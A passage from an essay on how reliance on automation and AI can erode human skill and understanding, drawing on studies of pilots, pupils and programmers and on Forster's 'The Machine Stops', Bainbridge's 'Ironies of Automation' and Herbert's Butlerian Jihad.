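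Casner and colleagues had no record of how these pilots performed earlier in their careers, so they can't show that anyone had declined. Some may never have been good at diagnosing failures. Casner and colleagues do describe an older experiment that offers some evidence of decline. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

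In the cockpit, pilots' manual skills held up fairly well, but their thinking skills declined. This is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about automation, that a craftsman's hands will forget their work. An autopilot doesn't force a pilot to stop thinking. Pilots are supposed to follow and check what the navigation computer does, which would keep them in practice. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, and found that their thoughts were off the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. The pilots whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The study had 16 pilots and didn't experiment on attention itself, so this could just mean that some pilots concentrate badly whatever the equipment. But it fits the idea that people lose the skill when they stop following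 the machine's work, and could keep it by following along.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

The best evidence on failure to learn comes from a randomised trial of mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the set-up. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised without AI, another used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and a third used a version with safeguards, which gave hints and held back the answer. Then everyone took a test without help.

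KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results:

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have wrongly concluded that the plain chatbot helped pupils learn. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils tried to use it as a "crutch" and, when they managed to, did worse on their own. The pupils also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. So the pupils, like the people in Asimov's story, did not notice their loss.

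The hint-giving chatbot deserves more attention than it gets. It prevented the harm, but the pupils who used it learned no more than the pupils without AI, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. Most of their extra success in practice apparently came from the chatbot's help.

Other experiments find a benefit. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared mathematics hints written by ChatGPT with hints written by human tutors, in a study of 274 people. It reports a learning gain of 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help, but the comparison with the human hints was inconclusive. ChatGPT wrote the teaching material, but learners could not ask it to do the work for them, which probably matters more than which model wrote the text. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by Microsoft,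 which sells such tools, likewise reports that general-purpose chatbots harm critical thinking when used without teaching safeguards.

### Programmers who let the machine write the code

Working professionals still have to learn new skills, and they too can fail to learn them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as possible. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

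The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this big would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is 15% of 27. Anthropic, the AI company where they did the work, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

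The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, and Shen and Tamkin have a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Several of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people material that was later on the quiz.

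Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
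| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People in the bottom three rows did about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. Working the way they did may help people learn, but the table is weak evidence for that because the groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them. Curious programmers may ask more questions and also learn more, with or without a machine. Mental effort seems to matter more than typing, since people who copied the AI's code out by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

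These programmers were less mistaken about their own learning than the Turkish pupils were. Those who used AI rated their learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. People who know this can go back and study, but they may not do so at work, when another task is waiting.

InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, quotes the objection that the trial measured how people learn something new rather than how AI affects programmers in general. This is correct, and Shen and Tamkin themselves list other limits. They measured only one hour, though people build skills over months or years, and the participants had no reason to care about Trio once they had been paid. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to hurry, as many workplaces do, which would push people towards handing the work to AI. In two early pilot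 studies, between a quarter and about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### Later studies and null results

Several studies from 2026 suggest that people who program with AI work faster but understand less. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 participants did programming tasks with AI and 26 without. The AI group took about 16 minutes, compared with 24 for the others, but scored lower on a quiz both immediately afterwards and later. Immediately after the session, 24% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the others. By the later test, the share had risen to 41% in the AI group and was still 4% among the others. Recalling a line of code is a minor skill, but it is a fair sign of whether someone had read the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports the same trade-off between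 productivity and understanding for coding agents, which carry out whole tasks with little human input. Shen and Tamkin had predicted that such agents would do more damage than the chat assistant they tested.

Some research finds no harm. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an experiment in which 69 learners aged 10 to 17 had access to a code generator and learned no less for it. People also lose some kinds of practice more than others. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software developers, respondents said that with AI they searched documentation much less, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems independently, about as much as before. If they are right, they still practice some of the skills that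 matter most. These are their impressions of their own work, though, and the pupils in Turkey were wrong about theirs.

The pocket calculator has the longest record of any machine taking over mental work in schools, and that record is mostly reassuring. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled the results of 79 earlier studies and found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching got better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic. The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and found gains when pupils used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm to pupils' skills.

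So far, Asimov has been wrong about calculators. One reason is that the pupils in these studies generally went on learning arithmetic by hand, because schools insisted on it. Another is that a calculator does only a small part of a problem. A child who wants to know how many buses 130 people need must still work out that this is a division and what to do with the remainder. The plain chatbot in Turkey could answer the whole question, leaving the pupil nothing to work out. The calculator studies are therefore good evidence that a machine is fairly harmless when it does part of a task for people who also learn to do it themselves. They offer little reassurance about a machine that does everything. The fourth-grade result suggests that age matters too, since children who are just learning to divide have the most to lose from using a machine to do it.

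### When it matters that a skill is gone

Most adults who have forgotten long division are no worse off. Losing a skill does harm in three situations, and outside them a skill is probably safe to give up.

Lacking a skill matters more when other skills depend on it. A pupil who never learns to rearrange an equation will struggle with physics, and a chatbot can't easily make up for that, because she won't understand its answers. This is the best argument for being stricter about AI use with children than with adults, because a trained engineer who stops doing algebra by hand has already got most of what she needed from it.

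Another is when people need the skill to check the machine. The quiz result on finding errors is worrying for this reason, since companies that have AI write their code rely on programmers to catch its mistakes. Better machines only partly solve the problem. They make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may take more skill to notice. Colonoscopy software can't make up for a careless doctor either, because it can mark only what the doctor has brought into the camera's view. (People also accept machines' answers that they are perfectly able to check, but that is a separate failing.)

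The last case is when the machine stops working and someone has to take over at once. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study faced this when their instruments failed, and a pilot near a stall has no time to relearn anything. When there is more time, a rusty skill matters much less, as long as somebody else still has it and can teach it. Aub had nobody to ask, and he got arithmetic back only because a few old computers had survived and were simple enough for one man to take apart and understand.

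## When no living person understands the systems everyone relies on

Aub could recover arithmetic because one man could take an old computer apart and understand it. The Machine in Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is far too big for one person to understand. It feeds, houses, entertains and doctors nearly the whole human race, and the people who maintain it each know only their own part. The story shows how a society can gradually stop understanding such a system while everyone keeps doing their job.

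### How the Machine stops

People live alone in identical underground rooms. Vashti, who gives lectures, knows several thousand people but rarely meets any of them in person. She presses buttons for food, music, hot baths and literature, and when she doesn't know which button to press, she checks the Book of the Machine. This works well until something unplanned happens. A passenger boarding an air-ship drops his Book. At home the floor would lift it back to him, but the gangway can't, so he leaves it there and Vashti treads on the pages as she boards.

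People also lose the wish to see anything for themselves. When Vashti first sets out to visit her son Kuno, she looks down the tunnel outside her door and retreats from "the terrors of direct experience". Some years later the authorities abolish the respirators that people need on the earth's surface. Hardly anyone objects, because a lecturer on the sea can assemble his lecture from others. "Beware of first-hand ideas!" one lecturer tells his audience, and he recommends studying the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators. The joke is about scholars, but it also has a practical side, since people who never look at the sea can't catch a mistake about it.

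The Machine's designers are dead. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and no one in the world understands "the monster as a whole".

Then Vashti begins to hear gasping sighs in her symphonies. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix them shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it accepts complaints only through the Mending Committee, which won't tell her whether anyone else has complained. Nobody fixes the music, and after a time she hears the sighs as part of the melody. Mouldy fruit and stinking bath water are likewise "bitterly complained of at first, and then acquiesced in and forgotten".

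Finally, the beds stop appearing all over the world, and nobody can get used to going without sleep. The Committee now admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. In the panic, the people of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. The communication system fails without warning, then the light and air, and Vashti and Kuno die with their city. But Kuno has met people who live in exile on the surface.

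Ignorance does these people little harm as long as the repair system works. When it fails, they can't repair it or anything else, and the committee responsible for the trouble controls what they hear about it. The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson argues that they died because they had adapted to a narrow and unreliable niche and couldn't move outside it when conditions changed, not because they had adapted to the Machine as such. On this reading, their lack of any alternative is more to blame than their comfort.

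### Why people might stop learning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, retold the story near the end of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on how to keep control of AI. The current use of "enfeeblement" in AI safety comes largely from him. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) credits him with naming the danger but argues that people's capacity to care is more at risk than their knowledge.

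Russell estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have lived on Earth have spent about a trillion years in total learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. They had to, because knowledge could survive only in the minds of the next generation, and a book does nothing until somebody reads it. Machines can both hold knowledge and act on it. Once they can run civilisation by themselves, people lose the practical reason to pass knowledge on, and Russell thinks the loss would be very hard to reverse. He also uses the cruise ship in *WALL-E* to illustrate the result.

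He calls the process a tragedy of the commons, in which each person makes a reasonable choice and everyone ends up worse off. Spending years on a skill may seem pointless to any one student if a machine already has it. If every student thinks so, humanity loses its autonomy. In his account, this can happen simply because the young don't learn, even if nobody forgets what they already know.

The figure of a trillion years of teaching makes the loss sound larger than it would be, because most of that time was spent teaching the same things, such as reading and farming, to one person after another. The risk of losing the ability to do a particular job depends on how many living people can do it and whether any of them is training a successor.

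People do learn things for other reasons. They still study chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But chess is a poor guide because it never had a practical use to lose, and few people would learn to maintain a sewage works as a hobby. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Russell says that grades, honours and Nobel prizes exist mostly because society needed competent people. He says the habit of rewarding learning might decay very quickly once society no longer needs them, though nobody can check this yet.

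Forster's people die because the Machine breaks, so a machine that never failed would remove that worry. It would not remove Russell's, because he considers his cruise a disaster even though it goes on forever.

Critch and Krueger worry about a third possibility, that weakened institutions would mishandle other dangers. Besides the inherited technologies already mentioned, they describe how an AI system could become a threat without changing. It might be safe at release because people can control it or survive its mistakes, then become unsafe once they no longer can. Their example is a war that destroys resources or coordination, but a slow loss of competence could have the same effect. Any safety test the system passed at release would then be out of date.

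The proposal to track abilities such as literacy, numeracy and working memory would probably have missed the problem in Forster's world. His technicians might have scored well on every test without knowing how the power station was connected to the beds. Someone would have to test whole organisations to find that gap, for instance by asking staff to trace a fault from one department to another.

### The operator who has to take over

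*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a real version of the problem in industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to human operators, who typically have to watch the system and take over when it fails. Because failures are rare, the operators get hardly any practice, and after years of watching, even skilled ones may lose their skill. They then have to take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual.

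The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do so. Written procedures help only with faults their writers foresaw. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then count on them to provide the intelligence.

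Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. She thinks automatic systems should fail obviously, like the beds in Forster's story, rather than gradually, like the music.

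Even a well-practised operator faces another problem. If engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than he does, they can't sensibly ask him to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". He can't follow the decisions as they happen, so he can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

For one generation, automation may look safer than it is. The first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand, so the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene, but a manager whose plant has run smoothly for ten years is unlikely to see that need.

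The paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and much of it concerns people who must act within seconds or minutes. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator had to act that quickly. Programmers usually have longer and can stop to read the code, though they may not understand it.

### Who understands the code that AI writes

Software is a good test of the fear in 2026, because AI writes much of it and programmers keep records of who checked what. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic put its own share above 80% for May. The companies reported these figures themselves, and all three sell AI that writes code. The figures also don't measure understanding, since programmers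 can understand code they didn't write.

Some people at these companies say they have stopped trying. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", wrote that staff have little choice but to use one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what another copy has produced. These three remarks don't show what most engineers do.

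The records of a single company provide better evidence. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a business-software firm gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month by using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. By the tenth month of the mandate, output per developer had nearly doubled, and the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

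Each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. The firm's code had also grown from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million, so there was much more to understand.

The firm did not have to undo or repair merged changes any more often than before. Perhaps reviewers had been spending time on changes that didn't need review. But these figures count only the faults somebody has noticed, and a team that doesn't understand its code may not notice a fault until it has to change the code years later. The firm was also an unusually keen user of AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound rather than an average.

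Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests got no review and that people often steered the AI instead of checking its work independently. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. So when people do review AI-generated code, they put at least as much effort into it or find more to object to. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, output had risen and people were making fewer review comments per line.

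Counting reviews can't show what the reviewers understood. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested understanding more directly, though they tested the people who had produced the code rather than the people who reviewed it. Each of the 35 participants wrote one small Java program alone and produced another with a chatbot. The experimenters then planted errors in both programs, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one. The participants, who hadn't known this test was coming, found on average 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

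The gap of 11% is modest, but the conditions made the code easy to understand. Each task called for only one method, a short self-contained piece of code, and the participants had produced it in the same session. The chatbot was also fairly weak. It failed one of the three tasks on all ten first attempts in the experimenters' own trials, so people had to look at what it wrote. Oertel and colleagues cite another experiment, with 54 students, in which those who built a website with a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. A study of 21 people found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

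Before AI, at least one person understood each change to a program well enough to write it. Now the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer, so nobody read those changes unless the developer who asked for them did.

Code review also helps a team learn its own system. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which collects programmers' accounts of losing track of their code, quotes one who says that review used to be "a conversation between developers" and has become a matter of validating what the AI produced. Some teams hand the repairs to AI as well. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer explains that the team has AI look into its bugs because "people cannot understand the code". Such teams rely on automated tests to check whether the repair worked. Their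 arrangement resembles the Mending Apparatus, the system that repairs the Machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", and so far it seems to be working.

### Specialists and machines

A good reply is that nobody has understood a whole modern economy for centuries. In 1776 Adam Smith listed the trades behind a labourer's woollen coat, from the shepherd to the dyer, and no one person could have practised them all. Each worker in a hospital or airport knows only a part of how it runs, like the technicians who tend Forster's Machine, though Forster makes this sound sinister. Specialisation works because someone understands each part and can talk to the people who understand the parts next to it. This sometimes fails even without AI, as when a firm depends on an old program and the people who wrote it left years ago.

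Bodkin and colleagues accept the point in the standard they propose for AI companies. They ask that some responsible human be able to explain each key aspect of a project without using AI, but no single engineer has to explain all of it. They also excuse engineers from explaining why a model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally understands.

If the "someone" who understands a part is a machine, some things improve. An AI model can explain a program at any hour, probably more patiently than the person who wrote it, and it doesn't leave the company. But its explanation is hard to check. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another who trained elsewhere and may well disagree, and the lecturer in Forster's story recommends ten different commentators. If an engineer doubts a model's explanation and asks a second copy, that copy has had the same training and is likely to make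 the same mistakes. A rival company's model would be a better choice, although its mistakes may overlap too.

Human specialists also tend to fail one at a time. When an electrician falls ill, the others in town keep working, but a fault in an AI model that thousands of firms use could affect all of them on the same day.

Specialists retire, so they have to train successors, but a firm that relies on AI to maintain its programs has less reason to hire beginners. Its senior engineers, like Bainbridge's operators, can supervise the automation mainly because they learned to do the work without it. When they leave, the firm may have nobody who can tell a good repair from a bad one. It could test this beforehand by planting a fault in one of its systems, as Oertel and colleagues did on a small scale, and giving its newest engineers a day to fix it without AI.

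## What Herbert's Butlerian Jihad was a revolt against

In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, unlike in Forster's story, somebody profits from people's ignorance of machines. Herbert set the novel more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt in which people destroyed their computers. He never told the story of the revolt, but he scattered remarks about it across six novels written over twenty years. These remarks contain three complaints: people let machines think for them, other people used the machines to rule them, and everybody picked up the machines' way of thinking. Anyone who now calls for a Butlerian Jihad against AI could mean any of these, or the war against robots that Herbert's son added later.

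### The Reverend Mother's lesson

The best-known explanation of the Jihad comes in the opening chapter of Herbert's *Dune* (1965). Paul Atreides, the fifteen-year-old son of a duke, meets Gaius Helen Mohiam, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, an order that trains its members to control their own bodies and manipulate other people. She makes him put his hand into a box that causes terrible pain, and holds a poisoned needle to his neck to kill him if he pulls the hand out. The test shows whether Paul is an animal or a human. Mohiam says an animal will chew off its own leg to escape a trap, but a human would bear the pain and wait for the trapper.

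Paul passes and asks why she tests people. She says it is to set them free. She explains that men once "turned their thinking over to machines" in the hope of becoming free, but this only let "other men with machines" enslave them. Paul quotes a commandment, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." She recognises it from the Orange Catholic Bible, the main scripture of their time, but says it should have read, "Thou shalt not make a machine to counterfeit a human mind."

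A likeness can be honest, as a portrait is, but a counterfeit is meant to pass for the real thing, so the Reverend Mother's wording makes the offence closer to fraud. She also replaces "man's" with "human", a word her order reserves for people who can overrule their instincts. Herbert may not have planned all of these differences, because the novel's glossary has a third version of the commandment, which combines the Bible's "likeness" with her "human mind".

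She then tells Paul that the revolt "took away a crutch" and "forced human minds to develop", because people had to found schools to train human talents. She has a stake in this view, since by her own account her order is one of the two main survivors of those schools and so owes its position to the ban. Her idea of freedom also allows one person to control another without a machine. Minutes earlier she had summoned Paul with the Voice, a trained way of speaking that compels people, and "Paul found himself obeying before he could think about it".

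Herbert returns to the revolt in an appendix on religion, where he describes "two generations of chaos" in which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and took up a new idea, "Man may not be replaced". He treats the revolt as a religious event. Afterwards, the leaders of religions whose followers "had spilled the blood of billions" began to meet, and the commission they set up produced the Orange Catholic Bible. The glossary gives that Bible's supreme commandment as "Thou shalt not disfigure the soul", which does not mention machines.

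The glossary also has an entry for the Jihad, reproduced in *Dune notes*, a collection of quotations and arguments on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website. Herbert defines the Jihad there as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and dates it from 201 to 108 B.G., or before the Guild, the body that later controlled space travel. That is 93 years, which is rather long for two generations. The entry shows that Herbert included conscious robots among the targets from the start. Herbert doesn't say there that the robots had ruled or attacked anybody, and their being targets doesn't show that they had, since crusaders have also burned books.

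The ban did not cover all automation. Herbert's glossary lists the "servok", a clockwork device for simple tasks, among the few automatic machines that people could still use.

### What Herbert added in the later novels

In *Dune Messiah* (1969), Paul's sister Alia practises against a fencing machine, the nearest thing to a robot in Herbert's imperial society. Herbert writes that people had once been "guided by an artificial intelligence, computer brains", and that owning such a device still suggested aristocratic vice. In *Children of Dune* (1976), Paul's son Leto, who has inherited his ancestors' memories, relives a sermon from the beginning of the Jihad. The preacher tells his congregation that "Humans must set their own guidelines", because machines cannot do it for them. He explains that reasoning depends on programming, then calls the revolt a "dump program" and human beings "the ultimate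 program". This is strange language for an enemy of computers, and Herbert may have meant it as a joke.

By *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto has ruled as a tyrant for thousands of years. He tells his steward that the target of the Jihad was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says humans had set the machines to take over their sense of beauty and the "necessary selfdom out of which we make living judgments". He blames the people who gave the machines this work, not the machines.

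Leto's other well-known remark on the subject circulates outside science fiction too; orinoco posted it in *Things we do without thinking*, on a forum about early retirement. Leto is testing Siona, a young rebel, and she accuses him of defying the Jihad by using a machine from the planet Ix. He replies that there is a lesson in that too, and explains the purpose of the ban he is breaking. Such machines "increase the number of things we can do without thinking", he tells her, and "there's the real danger".

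In 1911 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Leto's remark is nearly the opposite, though Herbert may not have read Whitehead. Both claims are overstated. Whitehead is right that a surgeon can pay more attention to the patient if she doesn't have to think about how to hold the scalpel, but Leto's objection would hold if she also stopped thinking about whether to operate.

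Herbert's suspicion of unthinking habit came from more than computers. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, an early study of the novelist, connects it with general semantics, a philosophy and training method that Alfred Korzybski developed in the 1930s. Korzybski argued that people confuse words with the things they stand for and are trapped by assumptions built into their language, but can be trained to notice this. Herbert studied the subject at about the time he was writing *Dune*, and for a while he ghost-wrote a newspaper column for one of its leading promoters. He liked to point out that students learning to read X-ray plates see things that aren't there because they expect to see them.

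### Three complaints that can come apart

The complaint that people handed over their thinking is the closest to enfeeblement. The Reverend Mother calls the machines a crutch and says that human minds developed once it was gone, so she believes that people had been capable of more but had no reason to find out. Losing a crutch may make a healthy person walk, but someone with a broken leg will fall, and she doesn't mention anyone who was worse off without the machines. O'Reilly gives the examples of a feverish patient who believes the thermometer over his own discomfort and the millions who trust a calculator over their own addition. Most of these people are right to do so. A thermometer measures temperature better than a patient can, though a doctor still needs the patient to say where it hurts.

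She leaves out a step in her complaint about power, since handing one's thinking to a machine doesn't automatically make anyone a slave. The preacher in Leto's memory comes close to supplying that step. If a machine's reasoning depends on its programming, then everyone who follows its advice is following whoever programmed it, even if they can still think well and merely find the machine convenient. People who had lost the habit of judging might also not notice when the advice began to serve somebody else.

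O'Reilly cites "2068 AD", an article Herbert wrote for a San Francisco newspaper in July 1968. Writing as though from a hundred years in the future, Herbert said that people had "revolted against computer control" around the year 2000 and destroyed most of the computers, because stored data had helped others to harass and persecute anyone whose views differed from the majority's. This grievance has nothing to do with people giving up their own thinking, since a government can use stored data against citizens who have never asked a computer for advice. O'Reilly thinks that contemporary fear of computers may have given Herbert the original idea for the Jihad, though he points out that the article came some years after the novel.

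The third complaint is that people come to judge as machines do. The clearest example in *Dune notes* is a man who worships "Routine and Records" and uses huge filing systems and Mentats, people trained to do the work of computers. He repeats the rule against machines in the image of the mind, but everything he does shows that he prefers "statistics to individuals". He has the attitude that Leto blames even though he has no forbidden computer.

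The Spacing Guild has a similar problem. Its navigators take a drug to see a little way into the future, which is how they steer ships. At the end of *Dune*, two of them tell the Emperor that they cannot foresee the outcome of the battle for the planet. He wonders whether they depend on this gift so much that they have "lost the use of their eyes and their reason". They are as helpless without their foresight as Forster's characters are without the Machine, even though they live under a ban on computers. If Herbert was right about them, relying on almost anything can weaken people.

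### Herbert's guide to home computers

In 1980, a year before *God Emperor of Dune*, Herbert and Max Barnard published *Without Me You're Nothing*, a beginner's guide that encouraged people to buy computers. The "you" in the title is the machine. In a passage quoted in *Dune notes*, Herbert says that the most important barrier to the useful development of personal computers is talk of "computer intelligence" that will one day defeat human intelligence. He calls this a scare story: "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen." He had used such drama himself in his novel *Destination: Void* (1966), in which a spaceship's crew builds an artificial mind that becomes something like a god.

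In the guide, Herbert also calls "electronic brains" the most misleading name yet for computers. That fits well with the Reverend Mother's version of the commandment, which forbids making a machine to "counterfeit" a human mind. If a computer is nothing like a mind, the danger is that people will mistake it for one.

The passage that seems hardest to reconcile with a holy war on machines says that it is "not our tools that are at fault". Herbert blames "how we use those tools and the beliefs we invest in them". In the same place he questions the power structures that have grown up around the systems people depend on. Whether this agrees with *Dune* depends on the complaint:

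| What went wrong | Does destroying the computers help? | Does a home computer for everyone help? |
|---|---|---|
| People let machines think for them | Yes, for the work the machines did | Only if people use it to think for themselves |
| The owners of machines rule everyone else | Yes, though rulers can find other means | Yes, as long as users really control their own machines |
| People judge as machines do | Not by itself | Not by itself |

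The guide and the novel agree most closely about power. In 1965 computers were very expensive, and governments, universities and large companies owned nearly all of them, so "other men with machines" was a fair description of who had them. By 1980 a family could own one. If the trouble is that only some people have machines, society can take them away from everybody, as it does in Herbert's novel, or give them to everybody, which is the solution his guide supports.

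Leto's remark about a "machine-attitude" and the guide's remark about beliefs also make nearly the same point about attitudes, and they come from almost the same year.

The Reverend Mother thinks the machines were a crutch that held people back simply by being available, and a computer in every house would make that worse. Herbert's answer in 1980 was apparently that a user who learns to program is exercising her mind. This was reasonable when home computers did very little until their owners programmed them. It's harder to apply to a chatbot, which will do the work for someone who has learned nothing about it.

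A reader could also avoid the conflict by not assuming that Herbert approved of the Jihad. He has a manipulator and a tyrant argue for it. In one of the last novels, Odrade, a Bene Gesserit leader, attributes its force to "mob motivation".

### Whether the name honours Samuel Butler

Readers often assume that Herbert named the revolt after Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*. In both *Erewhon* and *Dune*, people fought a devastating war over machines in the distant past and have lived under a ban ever since. Herbert was well read, so the name is unlikely to be a coincidence.

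The evidence for a link to Samuel Butler, however, is mostly that the name and subject match. O'Reilly, who interviewed Herbert several times in 1978 and 1979, mentions the fear of computers but not Samuel Butler when he discusses where the idea of the Jihad came from. Later writers who explained the name within the story chose other Butlers. In *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), edited by the literary scholar Willis McNelly, the leader of the revolt is a woman called Jehanne Butler, according to extracts in Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026). The later prequels have Serena Butler.

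Neither heroine rules out a tribute to Samuel Butler, because an author can name a character after a real person. McNelly also said that Herbert had agreed to write a prequel with him that would broadly follow the *Encyclopedia*, but Herbert died before they could finish it. This suggests that Herbert was content with Jehanne Butler as an explanation within the story, but it doesn't show what he had in mind in 1965. A tribute is likely but unproven, and even if Herbert intended one, he didn't adopt Samuel Butler's main argument about small steps.

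### How the revolt became a war against robots

Herbert gives "only the faintest outlines" of the struggle, Benjamín Labatut wrote in a 2024 essay on AI for *Harper's*. Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson filled in the story in three novels, *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), *Dune: The Machine Crusade* (2003) and *Dune: The Battle of Corrin* (2004). The first reached number seven on the *New York Times* bestseller list.

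Their story starts fairly close to the Reverend Mother's, with men using machines to enslave other men. Twenty ambitious people who call themselves the Titans exploit a complacent humanity's reliance on machines and conquer most of it. They later have their brains put into mechanical bodies so that they can live indefinitely. Then an artificial intelligence that the Titans designed overthrows them. In the passage that the bookseller Powell's reproduces, it seizes one planet, spreads to the others, names itself Omnius and holds its worlds "in an iron grip for a thousand years". The revolt begins when Erasmus, a robot who vivisects human prisoners, kills Serena Butler's small son in front of her.

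A child's death also starts the revolt in *The Dune Encyclopedia*, but there a medical computer makes the decision. The machine is doing a job that people gave it, and the horror is that they let it decide such a thing. Erasmus's victims, by contrast, never chose to depend on him, and a society in which everyone could multiply in their heads would hate him just as much.

The *Encyclopedia* also keeps some of the distinction between the machines and the attitude. In its account, the movement had "no higher objective than the destruction of the computers" after Jehanne Butler's death, and it dwindled as it ran out of targets. This implies that the movement once had a higher objective.

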